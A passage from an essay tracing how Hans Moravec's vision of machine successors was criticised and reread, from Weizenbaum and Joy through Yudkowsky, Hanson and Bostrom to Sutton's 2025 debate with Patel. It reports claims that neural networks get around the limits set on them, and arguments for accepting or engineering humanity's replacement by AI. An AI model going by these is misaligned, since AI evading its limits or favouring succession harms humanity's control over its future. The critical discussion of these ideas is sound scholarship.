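Weizenbaum's objection was much angrier. He had called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, Platt reported, and had said that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". Pörksen asked him to explain. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, saw little point in debating whether the machines were feasible, and expected them only in the distant future, if at all. He was worried about the idea, already spreading with the authority of science, that a person is "nothing more" than an information-processing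 system. The Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, which had helped to make mass murder seem legitimate, and he thought this idea could likewise destroy reverence for people and make the end of humanity seem bearable. He considered the information-processing metaphor useful and even necessary in research, and objected only to the claim that it was complete.

The comparison with the Nazis is unfair to Moravec. They degraded some people in order to kill them, whereas he described everyone in the same way, himself included, and wanted everyone to receive a pension. Calling a mind a pattern doesn't have to demean it either, since he valued the machines for being patterns too. But the narrower charge is accurate. The end of humanity did not alarm Moravec, because he thought whatever mattered about people would continue in the machines.

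Weizenbaum also told Pörksen that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do. Moravec had written that we should bow out when we can no longer contribute, which makes humanity's claim to go on existing depend on its usefulness. But he did not apply that rule to individuals. His retirement plan supports people from birth who never contribute anything, and he saw nothing wrong with their idleness. It is hard to see why humanity as a whole should have to be useful to go on existing if no individual has to be.

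Leithauser raised another objection, which applies even if everyone transfers their mind and nobody dies. He argued that people can understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh*, despite their distance from us, because they share the writers' helplessness in the face of death. A being that cannot die might not be human at all, and so "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". He probably overstated this. Modern readers still get a good deal out of *Gilgamesh* without sharing its gods, and a mind that competitors can absorb still has plenty to fear. But Moravec himself expected transferred minds to trade away their human parts until nothing recognisable remained, so the two men mostly agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it would be bad.

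Moravec had little to say about this. He told Platt that he didn't consider it a demise, and in *Robot* he mentioned, according to Easton, that "an angry few" reviewers had used words like "horrific" and "immoral". He gave his fullest answer in the 2026 interview, where, Huxiu reported, he argued from evolution that no species lasts for ever and that people will have to make way in any case. Clarke had argued similarly in a 1962 essay, quoted by Killheffer, which asked why we should expect our species to be immortal if no individual is. The comparison with individuals weakens both arguments, because everyone knows they will die and hardly anyone takes this as a reason to let somebody else decide when.

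## How writers on AI risk reread the vision, 2000 to 2014

Moravec's first critics mostly doubted that machines could be conscious, or disliked the idea of giving way to them. After 2000, several writers accepted much of his forecast about the power of machines but argued that the result could be catastrophic. Bill Joy attacked Moravec by name. The others described futures much like his but mentioned him in passing or not at all. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, whose first conference had published Moravec's *The Age of Robots*. They probably knew his forecast, but that does not show they were answering it.

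### Joy's case for stopping

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to 1998, when Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions to machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the passage despite its author. Around the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*, which he thought surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument.

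Moravec had written there that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, where marsupials had lived apart from northern mammals until a land bridge rose at Panama. The northern species had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, without meaning any harm. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive prices beyond what any human could pay. Governments could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while", by taxing the robots and using the revenue to support people.

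Moravec oversimplified the example. About a hundred species of opossum still live in Central and South America, and one has spread as far north as Canada. Weaker competitors can survive if the stronger ones leave them something to live on, as Moravec intended his pension to do for people.

Joy also quoted Moravec's view that humanity's main job in the 21st century would be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries" through laws requiring them to be nice, and his warning about how dangerous a person could become as an "unbounded superintelligent robot". In the 1993 plan, these were the reasons for the inbuilt corporate laws and the escape clause, which Moravec offered as precautions that would make a long retirement possible. Joy read these precautions as signs of how bad things would be, and called the passage about free markets a "textbook dystopia".

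Joy drew the opposite conclusion partly because he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success, and thought people overestimate their ability to design things. Moravec's plan needs laws that keep working inside machines far cleverer than the people who wrote them. A mistake would also be hard to contain, because a robot that can copy itself may become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Joy did not believe moving into the machines would save anyone. He thought a robot's existence would be so unlike a human one that the robots would "in no sense be our children".

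Joy considered two ways to avoid the danger. People might escape into space, but somebody would be responsible for those left behind, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Engineers might build defences, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed against self-copying molecular machines, but such a system might attack living things. Joy therefore recommended relinquishment, his term for giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own initiative, and that treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

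Moravec has a good reply to this. He had warned in the 1970s that a rival would continue whatever work the United States gave up, and the Soviet Union did roughly that when it signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biological weapons should also be much easier to give up than robots, because hardly anybody wants them, whereas each new robot would be useful to its owner. Joy admitted that the technologies he feared do not divide neatly into commercial and military kinds, and that checking compliance would mean inspecting private industry on an unprecedented scale.

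Even if relinquishment is impractical, Moravec's laws might not work. He had told Platt that the arrangement was unstable and that everything depended on how people designed it. Joy had spent 25 years watching people design much simpler things, and his doubts about their skill apply to Moravec's plan whether or not treaties would work.

### Losing one value

Yudkowsky started out much closer to Moravec. In December 1999 he joined a discussion of uploaded memories on the Extropians' list and gave figures like those in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He wrote that, by the Bekenstein bound, a hydrogen atom could hold a megabyte. Even at one byte per hundred atoms, a gram of matter could hold about 10¹⁵ megabytes. He doubted that a brain held more than 10¹² megabytes and thought 10⁹ more likely, so a gram would have room for between a thousand and a million people. Yudkowsky did not name Moravec, who had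 given the same figure for a hydrogen atom in 1992, and both men could have got it from the formula. He estimated only how many minds would fit and did not discuss what they would want.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treated what machine minds would want as an engineering problem. He set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent, and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. If its psychology differs, an AI will not pick up its makers' values by growing up among them, as a child does, so someone has to build those values in.

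Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in January 2009, in *Value is Fragile*. He does not mention Moravec, but he imagines an opponent with rather similar views, who is content to let the future go its own way, free of the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky said he had once believed this himself, having read the same science fiction, in which the heroes welcome minds unlike their own. He still had no objection to a galactic civilisation full of beings he could not understand, but he disputed the assumption that one would appear without anyone taking care to produce it.

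In his view, a future is worth having only if whatever shapes it has inherited human morals in detail and reliably, along with "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. He described three minds that have inherited almost everything:

- One lacks only boredom. It finds the best experience it can and repeats it until the end of time.
- Another values the right feelings but not what they are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
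- The last makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

A superintelligence without boredom would not notice that something was missing, because it would have no standard by which repetition is a fault. Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that every successful mind would get bored because a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options. He replied that finding those options requires only a limited amount of exploring. For example, a diner with no taste for novelty who spends a thousand evenings in a town with twenty restaurants can try each of them twice and eat the other 960 dinners at the best one.

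This example applies directly to Moravec, who welcomed the machines because he expected "far more interesting stories" from them. He had also predicted that people with faster minds would soon alter their own boredom. He wanted them to slow it down rather than remove it, but Yudkowsky considers boredom one of the last things anyone should adjust carelessly.

The argument also changes what counts as faithful inheritance. The machines might keep 95 per cent of human values after hundreds of redesigns, which sounds like a success. Whether it is one depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future good, each scored from 0 to 1, and the machines keep nine of them perfectly and lose the tenth:

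- If the scores add up, the future keeps 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent, of its worth.
- If they multiply, it keeps 1 × 1 × … × 0 = 0.

Moravec's comparison with children fits the first rule, since children who share most of their parents' values usually do well enough. Yudkowsky thought the second rule was closer to the truth for several human values.

He supported this mainly with examples, which not everyone will judge as he did. Someone who thinks pleasure is what makes life good might consider endless repetition of the best possible experience a triumph. Human cultures have also held very different values without becoming worthless. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, considered whether preserving a small core of values might be enough. They found it unclear what belongs in the core, and repeated Yudkowsky's worry that leaving out novelty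 could fill a solar system with minds that all have the same experience.

### The same expansion with a different goal

Yudkowsky described a failed future as a universe "tiled with paperclips", a reference to the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine can make paperclips from the atoms in people and planets without hating anyone.

Nothing in the physics of Moravec's expansion rules out a paperclip maximiser. It would need matter, energy and protection from rivals, so it would have reason to build the same probes and take apart the same asteroids as any other Ex. A machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would come even closer to his forecast. It would turn its limbs into processors, shrink the processors and search for shorter ways to do each calculation. A distant astronomer could not tell its territory from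 the cyberspace described in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. The machine would also fully meet Moravec's description of that cyberspace, in which every smallest action is "a meaningful computation". He described how matter would be turned into computation but gave no test for whether the results would be important to anybody.

Such a machine might survive competition among Exes. It would want a good reputation, because trading partners would help it get more matter, and it could follow a constitution that required it to keep agreements and calculate pi. Other Exes would judge it by its conduct, which might be excellent.

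Moravec's best answer is the Exes who were once human, because nobody needs to understand boredom to copy it along with the rest of a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point about machines developed from brain emulations, which, according to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, would "at least begin with something like our values". Mind transfer therefore provides the detailed inheritance that Yudkowsky demanded, at least at first, though Moravec expected former humans to sell off their human parts to stay in business. Mind transfer does not help with Exes that began as company divisions, which would start with corporate law and whatever their designers had added.

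He could also point to the number of Exes. Yudkowsky's warning is most frightening if a single mind shapes everything, because one omission then ruins the whole future. Moravec expected a great many minds with different constitutions, so value might survive in the population even if it is fragile in each mind. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 Exes have lost something essential. If the other 100 keep their share of the territory, a tenth of the galaxy still goes to lives worth living, which is far better than one planet.

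### The fastest colonists

The reply from numbers fails if Exes with human values lose their territory to the others. Hanson had worked out how something like this could happen before Yudkowsky wrote about fragility. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled space colonisation as an economist would, and he announced the paper on the Extropians' list that March. It does not cite Moravec. Hanson credited the idea to Carl Feynman's comment that selection might eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

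In the model, "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before getting there, so the first to land keeps it. Colonists may begin with any values at all. For example, suppose that two groups both travel 10 light years at a time at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. The patient group spends 80 years building a civilisation at each star before it sends out seeds, and the hasty group spends 30:

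- Patient: 10 light years ÷ (20 + 80) years = 0.1 of the speed of light
- Hasty: 10 light years ÷ (20 + 30) years = 0.2 of the speed of light

After 10,000 years the patient colonists have spread 1,000 light years and the hasty ones 2,000. The hasty group has had seven-eighths of the space within 2,000 light years to itself and reached most of the stars in the rest first, without having to attack the patient colonists or change their minds.

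Haste has a limit, because a young colony can afford few seeds and most seeds die on the way. Hanson assumed that colonists at the very front choose whatever solves this problem:

maximise x ÷ T, subject to N ÷ A ≥ 1

Here x is the distance between one colony and the next, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. If N were larger than A, more than one seed would survive, and some colonists could pull ahead by leaving a little earlier with fewer seeds. So at the front, N ends up equal to A. If A is a million, a colony turns its star's resources into a million seeds and loses 999,999 of them.

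The same pressure affects how colonists build each seed. In a typical case, a trillion plain seeds are as effective as a million that penetrate space twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate it four times as well. Doubling a seed's penetration is like halving the distance, so if one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, one in a million of the improved seeds does. Colonists at the front would therefore devote much of their resources to hardness and speed, and have little left for anything they might enjoy.

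Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns through the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Moravec had also imagined a race for raw matter at the frontier, but he expected the territory behind it to fill with thought. In Hanson's model, that territory is nearly empty and most of its resources are unused.

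Astronomy does not settle which of them was right. Hanson cited a survey of 230 Sun-like stars, none of which had as much as 1 per cent of its light intercepted by surrounding structures. That result is equally consistent with a wildfire that passed long ago and with nobody ever having come, but it counts against a mature cyberspace in our neighbourhood.

Hanson's model is more compatible with Moravec's forecast than the comparison to a wildfire suggests. Wei Dai, another member of the list, objected that pressure for speed might apply only at the borders and not in the interior. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to model it to find out. In the paper he acknowledged that slower colonists with different preferences might follow the first wave and use what it had left, and said that leaving them out was perhaps the paper's most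 serious gap. A second wave moving at 90 per cent of the speed of the first would have reached 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the volume. That second wave could carry out the conversion of matter into mind that Moravec forecast.

Hanson's selection argument also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. He later wrote more plainly that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). People who agreed on common rules before anyone left, and could make them last, might avoid the wildfire. But Moravec's plan gave emigrants complete freedom and let company divisions drift out of reach, which is close to the conditions under which Hanson's argument works best.

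### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

Moravec's Exes would still compete behind the frontier. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) examined what this kind of competition might do to minds. He mentioned Moravec once, in a note that lists *Mind Children* and *Robot* among speculations about a future ecology of intelligent agents. He criticized what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution's record gives us good reason to expect it to keep producing better things. He did not attribute this view to Moravec, but Moravec's history of the world, which rises from DNA through culture to machines, comes close to it.

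Bostrom argued first that life's record of success may be mostly luck. If life dies out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, anyone able to study its history must live on one of the others, and will see a long record of success. We would see the same record if success were nearly certain, so we can learn little about the odds from it. Even if intelligence was bound to arise, later steps need not be good.

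In Bostrom's main example, people upload their minds and then save money by buying mental services. An upload first hires a specialist firm to do its arithmetic more cheaply, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and competition gradually drives them out. The result may be an immensely capable economy of modules, none of which is conscious.

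In 1992, Moravec had told almost the same story about people in cyberspace, but he thought the buyer would still have a mind, though no longer a human one. Bostrom doubted that there would still be a buyer, and compared the result to a multinational company, which is complex and gets a lot done, but which most people assume has no feelings beyond those of its staff.

In a milder version the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes consciousness worth having, which for Bostrom includes humour, love, games, art and friendship. We enjoy these things because our ancestors' circumstances favoured creatures that did, but circumstances change. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible today would donate constantly to sperm or egg banks. Hardly anyone does, because evolution has not had time to adapt us to modern life. It would act much more quickly on minds that can copy themselves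 in an instant. Bostrom feared that the winners might spend all their time on dull work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

He gave three reasons to doubt the hope that art and play would survive as ways to show off, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better evidence of its quality than a poem. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in north-west America, at which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

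Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applied the argument to machines that are supposed to protect people. He feared that machines without a duty to respect human life and property might defeat those that had one, and then recycle human settlements as raw material. He compared the machines without this duty to Spiegelman's monsters, which emerged in the 1960s when the biologist Sol Spiegelman let strands of viral RNA copy themselves in a test tube. The strands no longer had to infect a cell, so shorter ones, which copy faster, took over. After 74 rounds of copying, they had lost more than four-fifths of their length. Sotala credited the scenario of outsourced minds to Bostrom and did not trace it back to Moravec.

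Bostrom repeated the idea ten years later in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called such a civilisation "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, quoted the passage and agreed with most of it. He argued that minds that can edit themselves and compete without limit will remove whatever doesn't help them compete. He reported that Hanson thought such a future would not necessarily be so bad. Alexander then imagined a rapidly expanding region full of tiny economic agents, in which an outsider would see only matter that seemed to follow strange new laws. This looks very much like Moravec's cyberspace, but Alexander doesn't mention him.

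The worry dates back to at least 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a society of unconscious machines would be complex but pointless. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes him. Good valued such a society at zero, but he rated many human societies below zero because most people in them had lived in misery.

### Could competition preserve what matters?

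Moravec knew that competition among Exes would be harsh, but he trusted it to produce something admirable. Bostrom countered this sort of trust with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the result good.

Moravec could defend himself with his own theory of consciousness, which gives a reason why competition would keep minds conscious. He thought a robot comes close to human consciousness when it has a rich model of itself and of others. Exes that bargain, judge reputations and look for hidden purposes in gifts would need such models. Those without them would lose, so if consciousness comes with the models, selection would preserve it.

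Bostrom's comparison with companies does not show that a system can keep track of itself and predict its rivals without anyone being aware of it, because a company does both through conscious employees. Moravec's theory may be wrong, but it gives a reason to think that the empty civilisation, which Bostrom presented only as a possibility, is less likely.

Bostrom himself answered the milder version. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that a blog reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he warned readers not to assume that emulated workers would be miserable just because the readers would hate to work all the time. Competition might favour workers who love their jobs. A galaxy of such workers would be much better than an empty one, though it would hardly provide the variety of stories that Moravec hoped for.

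Alliances might also protect less efficient agents, including those Bostrom called "eudaemonic", which keep their consciousness and their hobbies. If advanced minds could prove to one another that their commitments were permanent, eudaemonic agents could support one side in a war in return for permanent safety if it won. Moravec's Exes, with their reputations and stable constitutions, might be able to strike such bargains. Alexander offered a stranger hope in a part of his post he called "total crackpottery". Patterns in the economy might reproduce and evolve, as patterns can in the Game of Life, until they became living creatures whose physics was the economy. Moravec had similarly imagined life arising in odd places, but neither man gave a reason to count on it.

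To avoid depending on luck in war, Bostrom proposed a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It might be a democratic world government, a machine, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. A singleton could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that stayed conscious. A country that tried this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, which a singleton would not have.

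Moravec's Earth of 1993, with its taxes and its limits on companies, already works a little like this, but Moravec let anyone who wanted unlimited growth leave. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could delay widespread space settlement until it could send out colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on. In effect, he would keep Moravec's inbuilt laws but no longer let anyone escape them by leaving.

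Moravec's escape clause has some merit, though. Under his plan, people who hate the government on Earth can leave it, and no single mistake binds everyone for ever. Bostrom admitted that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. Whether that risk is worse than the risk from competition depends partly on whether competition really strips minds of everything that doesn't help them compete. Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason to assume either that it does or that it doesn't.

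### How the histories remembered him

By the time these arguments were familiar, people had begun to write the history of the subject, and Moravec got a small place in it. Muehlhauser's timeline lists only ideas he considered new, so it leaves out predictions of when AI would arrive. He credits Moravec with one idea, dated 1988, which is that people may need to rush towards AI despite the danger because it could help protect them from other threats to their existence. As evidence, he quotes the passage in *Mind Children* about viruses, asteroids and an expanding Sun.

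The date is ten years late, since Moravec had already used the argument in *The Endless Frontier* in 1978, including its last line about "a finite chance of surviving forever". The summary also makes him sound more protective of humanity than he was. In the quoted passage he asked how "our culture" could remain viable, and he thought culture could outlive the people who made it. Muehlhauser's version would suit someone who wanted to use a dangerous tool to keep people alive. Moravec was mainly arguing for machine successors to humanity, though he did expect tame machines to defend the planet for a time, so Muehlhauser's version has some basis.

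Others remembered him for his forecasts of computing power. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) listed him with Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil and Bostrom himself among those who had given reasons to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by mid-century. Sotala and Yampolskiy used his estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second to describe a danger of AI called a *hardware overhang*, in which computers become powerful enough for AI long before anyone writes the software. Once the software existed, its owners could run thousands or millions of copies at once.

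How near that danger seemed depended on whose estimate of the brain's computing power one accepted. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10¹⁶ operations a second. That was equal to a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, but only a tenth of a brain by Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷. Sotala and Yampolskiy cautioned that the supercomputer's operations were of a different kind from those in the estimates, so the comparison is rough.

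An overhang would upset Moravec's plan, in which robots would improve over four decades, giving voters time to write the laws and adjust the pension. But his own 1998 reasoning leads to an overhang, because he expected AI to arrive only once a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. At that price, $20 million would buy enough computing for 20,000 artificial people.

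## The dispute over machine successors, 2015 to 2026

The writers who reread Moravec up to 2014 were arguing about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Since then, people who own or run AI companies have joined the argument. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party in California in 2015 where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk debated the subject late into the night. Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, that life could fill the galaxy only in digital form, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk asked why such minds would not destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of prejudice against beings made of silicon. Tegmark credited *Mind Children* with inspiring a generation of people who shared Page's view.

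By 2026 Musk sounded more like Page. On 5 October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear, saying he hoped people would turn out to be more than a bootloader. Torres (2026) collected the reactions to the new post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post as a claim that we are building a successor species.

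Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader understandably alarmed people, because a bootloader's only purpose is to start something else. But he did not quite say that humans would disappear. A bootloader normally stays on the disk after the main program has started, and Musk says his company SpaceX exists to save humanity from extinction by settling other planets.

### Moravec's name in 2026

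In *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, Wright (2026) asked why people keep building something they say might kill everyone. The usual answer is that a hostile country, such as China, will build it first if they stop. Wright pointed out that people who give this answer assume superintelligence is inevitable, and traced their outlook to Moravec's 1987 talk on genetic takeover. Moravec had made the same argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

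Wright's examples of Moravec's heirs fit less well. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a columnist asked him whether the human race should survive, but then said yes. Another investor, Marc Andreessen, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in a 2023 manifesto. But by Wright's own account, Andreessen wants humanity to master the cosmos, which it could not do if machines had replaced it. Both men share Moravec's dislike of halting progress, but Wright quotes nothing from either that accepts the replacement of humans. Huxiu traced a more specific line of influence to Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from Kurzweil's graphs and the mailing lists where Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson discussed Moravec's questions.

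The phrase "mind children" has changed in meaning. Moravec used it for new beings, whose parents might keep up with them by uploading. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) begins with a Silicon Valley dinner, as recounted by a researcher who was there. The host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, since they could upload their minds instead. Someone who uploads instead of having children has neither biological children nor mind children in Moravec's sense.

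Gwern's interview questions of April 2026 are blunter than most of the published criticism. Gwern asks whether we have the right to create a species that will inevitably dispose of us, and whether a universe where humans survive without AI successors is better than one where the successors spread through the galaxy after humans have vanished. Another question is whether safety researchers such as Yudkowsky are "defending value, defending primates, or confusing the two". Gwern drafted the original list with the help of language models, and took the wording of that last question from a revised list by another model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

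Moravec answered some of this in his interview. According to Huxiu, he recalled a debate in Germany in which Weizenbaum said that they were really discussing the genocide of biological humans. The audience sided with Weizenbaum, but Moravec was not persuaded. He thinks the forecast is roughly on schedule, but he does not want to upload his own mind because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful. He spends much of his day talking with ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship design.

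Moravec has changed his view of how much control people will have. He did not take neural networks seriously in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. He now thinks that limits on such networks will not work well, because the networks already find ways around them. This removes the main safeguard in his 1993 plan, which was to build laws into the machines' motives, but he is as calm about the outcome as before.

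### Descendants without genes

Hanson's main point in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, was that future AIs are "literally our descendants", not aliens competing with us. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes this point. Hanson argued that people who instinctively want to fight such descendants are making "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours creatures that favour their offspring, even very strange offspring. He urged people to free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become.

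On Memetics, a blog about cultural evolution, accused him of a basic confusion. Genes and culture are separate lines of descent, and selection on one can oppose selection on the other. A gene that leads its carrier to give up c so that a relative gains b will spread only if:

r × b > c

Here r is the degree of relatedness, which is ½ for a child and zero for a machine, so no benefit to the machine can make up for any cost to the gene carrier's own family. A gene for stepping aside in favour of robots would die out, but an idea that leads people to build robots can still spread through teaching, as the ideas of celibate religious orders do.

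If Hanson meant cultural descent, then people who resist the machines are not making an evolutionary mistake, since selection on their genes favours resisting. Moravec distinguished cultural descent from genetic descent more carefully when he called the change a genetic takeover and wrote that DNA would lose its job.

The effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that began in 2022, base their case on physics instead of family feeling. In their founding notes, the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a co-author, both writing under pseudonyms, describe a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. They ask people to help this along and profess no special loyalty to biological life. They hope to carry consciousness to the stars, but growing energy use would not ensure that, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips would also use a lot of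 energy.

The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco (2025), in *The elephant in the space mission control room*, comes closest to Moravec's original picture. He expects AI, not biological humans, to found an interstellar civilisation and fill the universe with superintelligent consciousness. John Clark replied on a mailing list that a lightweight self-copying probe might reach a tenth of the speed of light and get to Alpha Centauri, four light years away, in 40 years. There it would build a data centre and load the AI's connection weights (the numbers that training set in its neural network).

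Prisco added that the AI could then build receivers and robotic bodies for human minds, which people back home would transmit at the speed of light. The signal would take four years to arrive, but sending a whole mind might take longer. If a brain holds 10¹⁵ bits, as Moravec estimated, a link that carries a million bits a second would need about 32 years to send one person.

Prisco expects humans and AI to eventually merge until the human part is tiny, and he thinks it important to see the results as "the fully human persons of the future". Moravec also expected this merging, but he said the result would no longer be human. A reader who cares about survival needs to know which parts of a person have survived, and cannot learn this from whether the result is called human.

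### Sutton and Patel

The most prominent scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", though he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades.

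Sutton opposes fear-driven control of AI. In Shanghai in September 2025, he argued that people and AI could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", without a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has also proposed treating some AI systems as citizens, though not self-driving cars. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that keeping powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical. Moravec's tame machines, by contrast, had no vote and were supposed to enjoy obeying. Sutton's proposal is closer to Moravec's society of Exes, whose cooperation worked best among equals.

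Sutton defended his position at length that same month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His case for inevitability had four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

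He concluded that either AI or people augmented by AI will succeed today's humanity.

Patel was generous to accept all four steps. If each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all four have a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance of holding. Each step would have to be about 99.7 per cent likely for the conclusion to be 99 per cent likely. The conclusion also covers two very different futures, one in which people disappear and one in which they augment themselves and nobody disappears.

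Events have given the first step some support. Wright reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed the call, but President Trump dismissed it as a conspiracy to benefit China. Agreement is hard to reach, but this doesn't prove that nobody will ever reach it.

Having agreed on the steps, the two men argued about how to feel about them. Sutton encouraged people to think positively. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thought success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. Taking what he called the point of view of the universe, he also counted four great stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed entities. Plants and animals are replicators, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence,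 whereas the makers of a designed mind understand how it works and can therefore change it in new ways. Sutton thought people could choose whether to see such minds as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

Present AI does not fit this contrast between copying and design. Engineers design the training process but only partly understand the network it produces, much as parents only partly understand a child's brain. If such networks take over before anyone completes Sutton's second step, succession will not be the move from replication to understanding that he admires.

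Patel objected that kinship should not make anyone comfortable, because the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very worried about handing over power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He thought people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is, and he considered the present "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have felt the same about the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering.

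Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to it because humans were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since other people want different things and this leads to conflict. He preferred that people work towards local goals, such as those of their own families. Patel countered that sensible parents don't plan for their daughter to run Intel, but they do try to give her values that would make her behave decently if she did. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel didn't think so, but said that people educate their children anyway. He suggested that an AI should at least be honest and refuse harmful requests.

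Sutton did not reject this. He said that people might teach general principles, and that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". He still expected the children to develop values their parents would find strange.

Patel's argument was stronger. Sutton began by celebrating the offspring and discussed their upbringing, which partly shapes their values, only when Patel raised it. Sutton's wish for voluntary change also conflicts with his first step, because if nobody can make rules for the whole world, nobody can guarantee that people who refuse a successor won't get one.

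### Successors that deserve the place

Other writers would accept succession only if the successors met certain conditions. The philosopher Derek Shiller went furthest in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He also argued that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with any traits we choose, and that their lives could be much better than ours. He concluded that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

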